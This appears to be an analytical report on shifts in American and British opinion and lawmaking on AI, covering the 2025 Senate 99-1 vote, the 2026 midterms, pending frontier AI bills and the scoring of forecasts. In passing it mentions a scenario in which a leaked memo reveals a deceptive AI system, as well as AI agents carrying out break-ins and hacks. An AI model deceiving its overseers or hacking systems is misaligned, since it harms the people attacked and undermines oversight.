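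Suppose that people's preferred strictness for AI rules, on a scale of 0 to 100, follows a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. If the current rules are at 40, 84 per cent of people will tell a pollster that they want stricter ones. If a new law raises the rules to 55, only 60 per cent will. This 24-point fall is more than twice the working threshold for an abrupt shift, even though nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be. If the law goes past the average to 65, only 40 per cent will want stricter rules. Lawmakers could easily mistake such a fall for a backlash.

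Voters can react in this way only if they notice what the government has done. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien report that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of the direction of national policy, and that the public as a whole responds to it, including people who are not especially well informed.

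Atkinson and colleagues find that the thermostat model describes issues on which the parties disagree, but not nonpartisan issues or those where values shift in one direction over decades. American parties have only begun to divide over AI, so a fall in public demand after a first major law is plausible but far from certain.

### Forecasting the timing and the size

Forecasters can use budget data to estimate how often changes of a given size occur, but not to predict when the next one will come. Baumgartner examined 197 yearly changes in total federal spending since 1791 and found five increases of more than 150 per cent, or about one every 40 years. Jones, Baumgartner and True (2002) call such changes unpredictable in *Policy Macropunctuations*.

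Some researchers have looked for a power law, a simple formula that links the size of a change to its frequency, which they would use to estimate how often enormous changes occur. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warn against this because the graphs commonly used to detect power laws can mislead. Epp and Baumgartner add that pooling every category discards the history of each policy, which a forecaster would need to judge whether that policy was ready to change.

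Voting rules are the best guide to timing, because the pivotal member usually changes on a known date. In Krehbiel's model, a new president and Congress quickly change the laws that the election freed from gridlock, then have fewer and fewer left that they can change. The Congress elected in November 2026 first meets in January 2027, but the president stays the same. Overriding his veto would still take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member voted, whichever party has the majority. Critics who emphasise parties would reply that new leaders can also change which bills reach the floor, so even a small change in seats can matter.

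Policy windows are only partly predictable. *Policy Windows* quotes Zahariadis's distinction between recurrent windows, such as elections and budget negotiations, and episodic ones, which a court ruling or a natural disaster may open. A forecaster can put recurrent windows on a calendar, but most will pass without a major law on any given subject. For episodic windows, tracking whether a bill already exists and how many votes it lacks is more practical than guessing when the next one will open.

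## How lawmakers have moved on frontier AI

Legislative support for a measure can change because lawmakers change their minds, because an election replaces them, or because they join a majority that has already formed. Forecasters need to tell these apart, since a lawmaker who only joined the winning side may leave it just as easily. All three have happened with AI since 2022, and the most lopsided vote so far is weak evidence that many lawmakers changed their minds.

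### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a clause barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the ban argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Senator Ted Cruz's committee that it would be difficult to comply with 50 different sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Governors and state officials from both parties opposed the ban, and critics objected that Congress would stop states from protecting people without offering any protection of its own.

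The Senate could pass the bill with a simple majority, but only if each clause affected the federal budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban so that states would lose federal money if they regulated AI. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this version, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Opponents then needed 51 votes to remove the clause.

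They were close to that number before the final week. In early June, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected every Senate Democrat to oppose the ban. On 27 June, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that most of the 47 Democrats seemed ready to vote against it, and named four Republicans among its strongest opponents: Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson.

That weekend, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, such as those protecting children online or stopping AI from imitating musicians. She withdrew less than 24 hours later, Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. The reason was apparently a letter from 130 organisations, which IAPP describes in a separate article. The organisations had noticed that the exemptions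 covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so the ban could still block a child-safety law. Cruz would not remove those words. On Monday 30 June, Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to strike the whole clause, and the Senate voted shortly after four the next morning.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Republicans known to oppose the ban | Votes to strike it |
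|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Four Republicans are on record against the ban | 4 | 51 |
| 28–29 June | Blackburn agrees to a compromise | 3 | 50 |
| 30 June | Blackburn withdraws and joins Cantwell | 4 | 51 |
| 1 July | The Senate votes | 52 | 99 |

The first three totals assume that every Democrat would have voted to strike the clause and that the other three Republicans would have kept their positions. If so, Blackburn had the deciding vote, and by changing her position over two days she first saved the ban and then ended it. Cruz later gave a similar account, saying the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had not backed out.

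The other 48 Republicans joined in a single night, and it is hard to believe that they had all been persuaded. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal, even though he said Trump had called the compromise a terrific agreement. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes The Hill's report that Cruz acknowledged many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". The only senator to vote against removal was Thom Tillis, who also opposed the wider bill and had just announced his retirement.

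Once opponents had a majority, voting for the ban could no longer save it, but it could still cause senators trouble in their home states. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell's side, counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the ban's opponents. Republican leaders also had the rest of the bill to protect. Two of their senators had already said they would vote against it, and The Washington Times (2025) calculated that the leaders could lose only one more. Dropping the unpopular ban removed one possible reason for another Republican to defect. The bill passed 51 to 50 later on the day of the 99-1 vote.

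In Granovetter's terms, most Republicans seem to have had nearly the same threshold, and to have joined the other side together once it had a secure majority. The votes jumped suddenly, but only after the outcome was settled. In a cascade like Granovetter's riot, the people who join early determine whether the rest join at all, and at most a handful of senators played that role here.

Opposition among conservatives had probably been growing for weeks without appearing in any count. The Associated Press reported that the ban seemed likely to pass until governors, think tanks and activists on the right campaigned against it. One activist, Mike Davis, urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators. Senator John Cornyn of Texas had told reporters he was concerned, and other senators may have told only their colleagues. So the change of opinion was somewhat larger than one senator's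 reversal, though far smaller than 48 votes. Federal limits on state AI laws also kept their Republican support. The following year, a Republican congressman introduced a bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years.

A forecaster who had counted members' declared positions on 27 June could have expected a result of about 51 to 49, which would have predicted the outcome correctly but missed the margin by 48 votes. Such counts work well for predicting whether a proposal will pass, but members who dislike being on the losing side can make the margin almost any size.

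### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Officials answering a confidential survey aren't tempted to join the winning side. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on two surveys of elected county, city and township officials across the United States. The first, in spring 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, received 524 responses, and the second, in spring 2023, received 504.

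| Officials' answers | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated (all officials) | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| AI should be regulated (Republicans) | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| AI should be regulated (Democrats) | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% | +20 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% | −15 |

With samples of this size, chance could explain a difference of about 6 points among all officials. If each survey included about 200 Republicans, chance could explain about 9 points among them, far less than the 25-point change. The Democratic change is close to what chance could produce. The Republican change occurred between surveys about a year apart and is the largest abrupt shift in any American measure of opinion on AI covered here.

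Support for regulation rose more among Republicans than among Democrats, but Republicans did not necessarily respond more strongly to events. Three-quarters of Democrats already supported regulation in 2022, so few were left to convince. The share who did not support it fell from 57 to 32 per cent among Republicans, a reduction of 44 per cent, and from 25 to 16 per cent among Democrats, a reduction of 36 per cent. By this measure, the two parties moved almost equally, as they did in Pew's surveys of the public over much the same period.

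Elections alone can't explain the change. If the local elections of November 2022 had replaced a quarter of the Republican officials and the rest had kept their views, 143 per cent of the newcomers would have had to support regulation for the total to reach 68 per cent, which is impossible. Many officials who stayed must have changed their minds, unless the two surveys attracted different kinds of people. That is a real possibility, because an official with no interest in AI might have ignored the first survey in 2022 but answered the second, when AI was widely covered in the news. The 2022 result may also have been unusually low, which a third survey would help to rule out.

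These officials also committed themselves to very little by saying that AI should be regulated. Of them, 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make them. Their support also varied by policy. While 80 per cent supported stricter data privacy rules and 72 per cent supported rules to make AI systems safe and fair, only 24 per cent thought a universal basic income would be a good response to AI.

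Hatz and colleagues note that members of Congress proposed 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before. Congress passed no comprehensive law. State legislators introduced 191 bills, of which 14 became law. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues would expect this pattern, with more movement in the early stages of lawmaking than in the final ones.

Hatz and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect further jumps in support as AI advances, but a single jump is weak evidence for that. AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, yet the share of the public who told Pew they were more concerned than excited hardly changed. People's first encounter with a chatbot may have shocked them more than any later improvement.

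### A campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), began briefing members of the British Parliament in September 2024. It asked them to sign a public statement that begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads consider the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. By February 2026, more than 100 members from across the political spectrum had signed, roughly 7 per cent of the about 1,450 members of the two houses.

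The campaigners planned for a cascade, expecting the first signatures to be hard to get and later ones to be easier as members heard about the issue from each other. They say that growth has begun to compound, but they have an obvious interest in making their support look unstoppable.

The starting date and the total in February 2026 can't show whether this is true, because steady growth of about six names a month would have reached 100 in those 17 months, and so would growth from three early signatures that doubled about every three and a half months. The two paths differ most in the middle. By the early summer of 2025, steady growth would have produced about 50 names and compounding growth about 17, so a dated list of signatures would show which path was followed.

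The number of meetings is a hint about whether support spread between lawmakers by itself. One of the group's campaigners had briefed more than 70 lawmakers by May 2025 and had doubled the number of meetings by February 2026, averaging about nine meetings a month in the first period and eight in the second. If support spread by itself, each meeting should have produced more signatures over time, or members should have signed without a meeting. If each meeting produced about the same number throughout, the total number of signatures measures the campaigners' effort and would stop growing if they stopped.

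Members who agree to a briefing are also likely to be interested already, and some may have held this view for years without anyone asking them to express it. But almost none of the support came from new members replacing old ones. The last general election was in July 2024, before the campaign started, so nearly all the signatories were already in Parliament.

The parliamentary staff whom the campaigners first consulted said nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The staff were wrong, possibly because they overestimated the political risk of signing. Signing in Britain does not mean supporting a particular law, and the group has since begun asking for a ban on superintelligence, which is a much larger commitment. The available evidence best fits gradual growth in public positions. Growth may be accelerating, but this has not been shown.

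### Warnings without a vote, September 2026

In the United States, the warnings from AI company employees and executives in September 2026 came eight weeks before an election. Members of both parties quickly revived bills they had already written. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote on their proposal for a federal programme to test advanced AI systems. In their letter, they argued that the summer's break-ins had removed any doubt about what AI agents could do, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Other members promoted bills on safety standards or a "kill switch" for shutting down AI systems.

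None of these bills had enough support to pass. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had agreed on a plan, and that Republican senators had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, indicated that the House would not act before its six-week recess. Republican senator John Kennedy wanted the Senate to approve a narrow kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a procedure any senator can block. He told Everett and Gold (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that a wider AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably for the rest of the year.

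Opponents of new rules gave several reasons. Johnson thought the warnings of human extinction were overstated. He said that companies could regulate themselves and were free to slow down, but that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Trump called the warnings a hoax and thought the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Tillis disagreed that the warnings were a hoax, but wanted the industry to propose rules first, some of which Congress might then make law. In 2025, Cornyn had doubted that Congress could write rules that would keep up with the technology.

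Some lawmakers who agreed that AI was dangerous disliked the available bills. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act together, but it lost support among Democrats and safety advocates because it would override state laws on AI development for three years. Lawmakers recognised the problem and had proposals, but their leaders had not agreed to act, so the policy window closed without a vote.

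### Did the election change minds or members?

On 3 November, Democrats won both chambers. They flipped nine Republican Senate seats, the most since 1958, and will go from 47 seats to 56, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). In the House, they had won at least 259 of 435 seats by 1 December, with a recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana still to come.

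Few of these gains can be confidently credited to AI. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes a campaign defined by the cost of living and perceived corruption. CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026) reports that the war with Iran and high fuel prices made more Senate seats competitive in the final months.

AI nevertheless seemed to play a large role in voters' choices, according to an NBC exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor, for a total of 56 per cent. According to other reports, the question covered "AI and data centres" together, so a voter worried about electricity bills and a voter worried about losing control of AI would have given the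 same answer.

The question also let people name as many major factors as they liked. The Argument's poll is a better measure of salience because it allowed only two issues, and 6 per cent of voters named AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that a separate exit poll also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one.

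Votes on data centres were more decisive. Voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict them, 21 of them in Ohio, and sided against the industry on all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Other counts differ slightly. National polls had already found large majorities against new data centres, and opponents tend to get measures onto the ballot where they are strongest, so these results don't show that opinion had shifted. But politicians who had dismissed the polls now have actual votes to consider, and research suggests that many state legislators misjudge what voters want.

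Opposition to data centres may have helped Democrats. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 48 per cent of those who opposed data centres intended to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 per cent for a Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have come to oppose data centres because many Democratic candidates were promoting that position.

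To separate a change of members from a change of minds, one can divide the total into two parts:

change in supporters = (net change among members who stayed) + (supporters among newcomers − supporters among those they replaced).

Turnover in membership contributed nothing to the 99 to 1 vote. In November 2026 it accounts for all nine of the Democrats' new Senate seats. How much sitting members have changed their positions is unknown, because neither chamber has held a recorded vote on a major frontier AI safety bill that could be compared with a later one.

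Some politicians changed position under pressure. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but during 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. His opponent called this a pause in name only, and a watchdog found that the state was still issuing some permits. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate, also changed sides. Both men lost their elections. Political positions in Texas therefore changed abruptly within a year, and officeholders changed soon afterwards, but we can't infer from either change what Abbott or Paxton privately thought.

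The industry had tried to push politicians the other way. Ahead of the election, technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million to defeat politicians they considered unsupportive of AI development. The money would go through two super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In a threshold model, such spending makes it politically riskier to be among the first to support new rules, even for lawmakers who never face an attack ad.

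Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters rejected industry-backed candidates. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a seat in the House. If lawmakers conclude from these results that industry money is less dangerous to them than they feared, more of them may be willing to speak out. But the election was one-sided, and many candidates without industry money also lost, so the results are weak evidence about what the spending achieved.

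### What the new Congress can pass

The election changed how many Republican votes a bill needs. The numbers in the table apply if every Democrat supports the bill and every member votes. Independents who sit with the Democrats count as Democrats.

| Chamber | Democrats | Republicans needed to pass a bill | Republicans needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, until January 2027 | 47 | 13, to end a filibuster | 20 |
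| Senate, from January 2027 | 56 | 4, to end a filibuster | 11 |
| House, from January 2027 | at least 259 | 0 | up to 31 |

Finding four Republican senators to support a moderate AI bill seems feasible, since Hawley alone has co-written two. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House would have to defy the president. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto", though he added that the two sides would probably make deals at some point.

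Democrats must also agree among themselves. The National Law Review lists licensing, liability and taxation among the issues that divide them. Democratic and bipartisan proposals range from testing to an outright ban. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of the field as of mid-November, describes most of the main ones.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
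|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require safety plans, independent audits and incident reports, and let the government suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the government order a shutdown |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems |
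| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Make developers and operators liable when AI agents hack others |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |

The FRONTIER Act shows how a larger majority can make it harder to keep bipartisan support for a bill. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan then began rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats can pass the new version in the House on their own, but it would still need four Republican votes in the Senate. Many Republicans want uniform national rules more than anything else in an AI law.

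Committee leaders may also slow AI legislation. Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper proposed a separate Senate committee on AI because he thought his party had achieved too little in three years, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Several incoming heads of existing committees did not endorse the idea, and some in the House lobbied against a similar panel to protect their own authority. Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' re-elected Senate leader, had taken no public position by 1 December.

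Congress moved faster on related matters. On 9 November, the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on building permits that includes protections against higher electricity bills caused by data centres. At least 20 Democrats must have voted yes, even if all 53 Republicans did. But the vote was only to begin work on the bill, and it is weak evidence of anyone's view of frontier AI.

Lawmakers also pushed to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. In November, a scandal over a relationship between the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset added momentum to proposals for tighter controls. Several bills already existed, and Congress could enact them through the annual defence bill, which it has to pass. The House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to it. In this case a problem, ready proposals and political will did coincide,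 although the scandal had nothing to do with AI systems escaping control. Congress had not finished the defence bill by early December.

Some Republicans also appear to be reconsidering frontier AI. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, and a few Republicans have joined Democrats on proposals to slow AI development. But an Associated Press report carried by WPXI in early December found no consensus on which core ideas could become law. In the same report, Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt frontier AI development, predicted that opposition to regulation would eventually break "dramatically". Like ControlAI's claim of compounding growth, this forecast of a cascade comes from a campaigner.

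Such claims will be easier to check in the new Congress, because sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and collect new signatures. Analysts can then compare what members who served in both Congresses signed each time. If returning Republicans who did not sign the FRONTIER Act in 2026 sign a similar bill in 2027, they have changed their positions. If only newcomers add to the total, the election explains the growth.

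## How good the forecasts have been

Phil Aroneanu's prediction that opposition to AI regulation will break "dramatically" has no date and no probability, so no outcome could prove it wrong. Many published predictions about AI and public opinion have the same defect. Of the few that are precise enough to check, most were too early about when the public would care about AI or protest about it.

### The Brier score

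Forecasters usually grade probabilities with the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let *p* be the probability someone gave an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over *N* forecasts,

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. A 70 per cent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

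Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating. If someone believes that an event has a probability of *q* but announces *p*, they should expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. With a real belief of 70 per cent, the expected score is 0.21 for announcing 70 per cent and 0.30 for announcing certainty.

Low Brier scores are easy to get when events are rare. If abrupt shifts happen in 5 per cent of years, a forecaster who says "5 per cent" every January will average 0.0475 without knowing anything about the year ahead. A score is therefore informative only when compared with that of a simple rule applied to the same questions.

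### The record on public opinion

The best-documented test is a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop by the end of 2025. One question asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the share was about 0.4 per cent in 2024, the median forecast for 2025 was 2 per cent, and the result was about 0.6 per cent. A forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.2 points, while the median forecast missed by about 1.4. A few people forecast more than 5 per cent, some because they expected job losses and safety worries to draw public attention.

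Some forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. On this question, 73 per cent of the 111 valid ranges contained it. That is close to 80 per cent, but it is weak evidence of how well the forecasters judge their own uncertainty, because they were all forecasting the same result. If a surprise had pushed that result to 6 per cent, nearly all of the ranges could have missed it.

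AI Digest recruited participants mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who think about AI a lot may overestimate how much others think about it. Even the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the whole survey, judged her own forecast of public salience somewhat too high. But AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its own staff, who expect very rapid progress in AI, did better than most on the public salience question.

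The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were, an institutional signal. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65 per cent for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, with an average of 0.26. Answering 50 per cent each time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25, but three related questions about one company are far too few to judge skill. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters overestimated the company's reluctance to report rising risks and underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biological weapons. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

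### A scenario, some markets and a predicted backlash

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. In it, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, amid fears about jobs. By July 2027, 25 per cent of Americans approve of the leading AI company and 60 per cent disapprove. In October 2027, after a whistleblower leaks a memo about a deceptive AI system, 20 per cent name AI as the country's most important problem.

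Only the protest was predicted to happen by the end of 2026, and that prediction looks wrong. The highest count for any of that year's AI marches was 500 people, in London in February. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) describes students walking out of classes as part of a nationwide protest but gives no headcount. Walkouts on many campuses could add up to thousands of people, but the scenario described a single crowd in Washington.

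Kokotajlo and colleagues called much of the scenario guesswork and attached no probabilities to these details, so a Brier score can't be calculated. One wrong detail is weak evidence against a scenario with hundreds of them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, but it did not grade any statement about public opinion. There is no particular reason for opinion to keep pace with the technology, but if it were late by the same proportion, the Washington protest would happen around autumn 2027, and 20 per cent of Americans would name AI as the top problem in early 2029. On the same kind of question, the share naming civil rights rose from about 5 to 48 per cent within months in 1963, so 20 per cent is possible for an issue that suddenly dominates the news.

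Prediction markets give probabilities, which makes them easier to score. In December 2025, traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, gave a 22 per cent chance that Gallup would find at least 1 per cent of Americans naming technology as the top problem before the end of the year. The forecast is listed among the related questions on Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?*. Cotra gives Gallup's December figure as 1 per cent. If Manifold used that figure, the answer was yes and the market's score is a poor 0.61. The AI Digest survey averaged results over a longer period and got about 0.6 per cent, which rounds to 1, so the answer could depend entirely on rounding.

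The choice of poll matters even more in forecasts for the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast for net favourability towards AI, the share of optimists minus the share of pessimists, was +4 points. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* expected about −14, judging by the middle of their bets. Cotra had started from a David Shor poll that showed +4.4, and the market from a YouGov poll that showed −11. The forecasts differ by 18 points, but the polls already differed by about 15.

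The YouGov market can also be settled using either of two questions, one about AI's benefits and drawbacks and the other about its effect on society. The two could easily give different answers in the same week, so traders are betting partly on which one YouGov asks last.

Brookings' article *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) appeared five weeks before the Senate's 99 to 1 vote. It predicted that "the political tides will turn" as problems with AI accumulated, but gave no date or probability. That vote and the local votes against data centres arguably support the prediction, as does the 67 per cent of adults who disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in October 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). However, Pew's measure of concern has stayed flat, and there is still no major federal law. The article also described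 doubts about technology as unusually bipartisan, but Democrats have since become more concerned than Republicans.

Brookings could have made such a prediction checkable by giving, say, a 40 per cent probability that the share of people in Pew's surveys who are more concerned than excited about AI would reach 60 per cent by the end of 2026. The share was 52 per cent in June 2026, the year's only reading, so this hypothetical forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.16.

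| Forecast | Probability or value | Result | Score or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology named top problem, end of 2025 (AI Digest survey, from late 2024) | 2% | About 0.6% | 1.4 points too high |
| OpenAI raises three risk ratings in 2025 (same survey) | 60%, 30%, 65% | All three raised | 0.16, 0.49, 0.12 |
| At least 1% name technology, by end of 2025 (Manifold, December 2025) | 22% | Yes, on Gallup's rounded figure | 0.61 |
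| At least 13% think AI does more good than harm, 2026 (Manifold, December 2025) | 33% | Depends on Gallup's 2026 survey | 0.45 if yes, 0.11 if no |
| Net sentiment below zero in YouGov's last poll of 2026 (Manifold, April 2026) | About 85% | Due at year's end | 0.02 if yes, 0.72 if no |
| Technology named top problem, December 2026 (Cotra) | 2%, with a 60% chance of 1–7% | Due at year's end | None yet |
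| Net favourability towards AI, end of 2026 (Cotra) | +4, with a 60% chance of −10 to +8 | Due at year's end | None yet |
| Protest of 10,000 in Washington, late 2026 (*AI 2027*, April 2025) | No probability | Largest counted AI march, in London, had 500 | Cannot be scored |
| Leading company's net approval, July 2027 (*AI 2027*) | −35 | Not due | None yet |
| AI named top problem, October 2027 (*AI 2027*) | 20% | Not due | None yet |
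| A backlash against AI (Brookings, May 2025) | No probability or date | Depends on the definition | Cannot be scored |

### Predicting whether a bill will pass

None of these forecasts gave a probability for an AI bill, for the ban on state laws or for a legally required pause, so they can't show how well people forecast AI law. Statistical models of Congress have a longer record, though not on AI.

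In a 2017 study in the journal *PLOS ONE*, John Nay trained a model on bills from past Congresses, used it to predict whether each bill in the next one would become law, and repeated this up to the Congress that ended in January 2015. Of nearly 70,000 bills introduced from 2001 onwards, 2,513 became law, or about 3.6 per cent. Someone who predicted that every bill would fail would have been right more than 96 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore no use as a measure of a model's skill, which depends on picking out the few bills that pass.

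Nay compared a model that used only a bill's circumstances, such as whether its sponsor belonged to the majority party, with one that used only its text. Circumstances predicted the fate of newly introduced bills better, while text did better when the model used the latest available version. Combining the two always worked best. A bill that committees have rewritten has usually already cleared some of the obstacles, which makes the text's later success less impressive. Forecasts made a year ahead should perform more like those for newly introduced bills.

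These models forecast each bill separately, but ideas often become law inside a different bill. The ban on state AI laws was one clause of a huge tax and spending bill. A model could have correctly given that bill a high chance of passing without forecasting anything about the clause. Lawmakers also want to attach the proposed limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. If the limits pass that way, the bills that first proposed them will count as failures.

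Models also lack data on private negotiations. Marsha Blackburn accepted a compromise on the state-law ban and abandoned it within two days, and nothing in the bill's text or its list of sponsors would have revealed her reversal in time. Because Congress has never passed a major law on frontier AI safety, a model has to learn from laws on other subjects.

A question about whether Congress will pass any AI safety law also deserves a higher probability than a question about one particular bill. If five such bills each had a 4 per cent chance of passing and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18 per cent. In practice they would all face the same president and the same Senate rules, so the true figure would probably be lower, though still higher than for any one bill.

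### Building a forecast from a base rate

A forecaster can start with the base rate, which is how often something usually happens, and adjust for signs that this year is different. All the rates in the following example are invented.

Suppose an abrupt shift in opinion on AI happens in 5 per cent of years. Some indicator, perhaps a rise in salience, appears before 60 per cent of shifts (its hit rate) and in 15 per cent of the years without one (its false-alarm rate). In 1,000 such years there would be 50 shifts, and the indicator would appear before 30 of them. It would also appear in about 142 of the other 950 years. Of the roughly 172 years with the indicator, 30 would therefore bring a shift, or about 17 per cent. As a formula, which statisticians call Bayes' theorem,

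P(shift | indicator) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.03 / 0.1725 = 0.174.

When the indicator is present, the probability of an abrupt shift more than triples, but five times out of six no shift follows. When it is absent, the probability falls to 20 in about 828, or 2.4 per cent.

A second indicator with the same hit and false-alarm rates would raise the probability of a shift from 17 to 46 per cent, but only if the two indicators were independent both in years with a shift and in years without one. If the second merely duplicated the first, the probability would stay at 17 per cent. News coverage and salience usually rise together, so a forecaster who counted them as separate evidence would be badly overconfident.

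The result depends heavily on the base rate. The indicator raises the probability of a shift to only 4 per cent if the base rate is 1 per cent instead of 5, and to 31 per cent if the base rate is 10 per cent. Smith's results for the General Social Survey suggest a base rate of about 1 per cent for a single question between one reading and the next. Five unrelated questions at 1 per cent each would have a 4.9 per cent chance of producing at least one shift, so 5 per cent is a reasonable starting point for someone who watches several questions. AI polls have jumped more often than that since 2022, but four years is a short record, and pollsters repeat questions that they expect to change.

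Even a good indicator improves the score very little. A forecaster who always said 5 per cent would average 0.0475, and one who used the indicator correctly would average 0.0443, an improvement of 7 per cent. Scores vary so much by chance from year to year that it would take about 600 independent yearly forecasts to show, at the usual 95 per cent level, that the indicator helped. Nobody can collect that many on one question about AI, but forecasters could collect them in ten years by using sixty unrelated questions on many subjects.

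### Which indicators a forecaster can observe

| Indicator | How to observe it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Polls on the most important problem | Gallup puts AI in a wider technology category, usually at 1% or less |
| Party agreement | Polls split by party, leaders' statements, sponsors from both parties | Annual polls are slow, and leaders can reverse themselves |
| Pending bills | Public records of texts and sponsors | Shows readiness to legislate, not public opinion |
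| Beliefs about others' views | Asking people to estimate what share of the public agrees | No regular series on AI |

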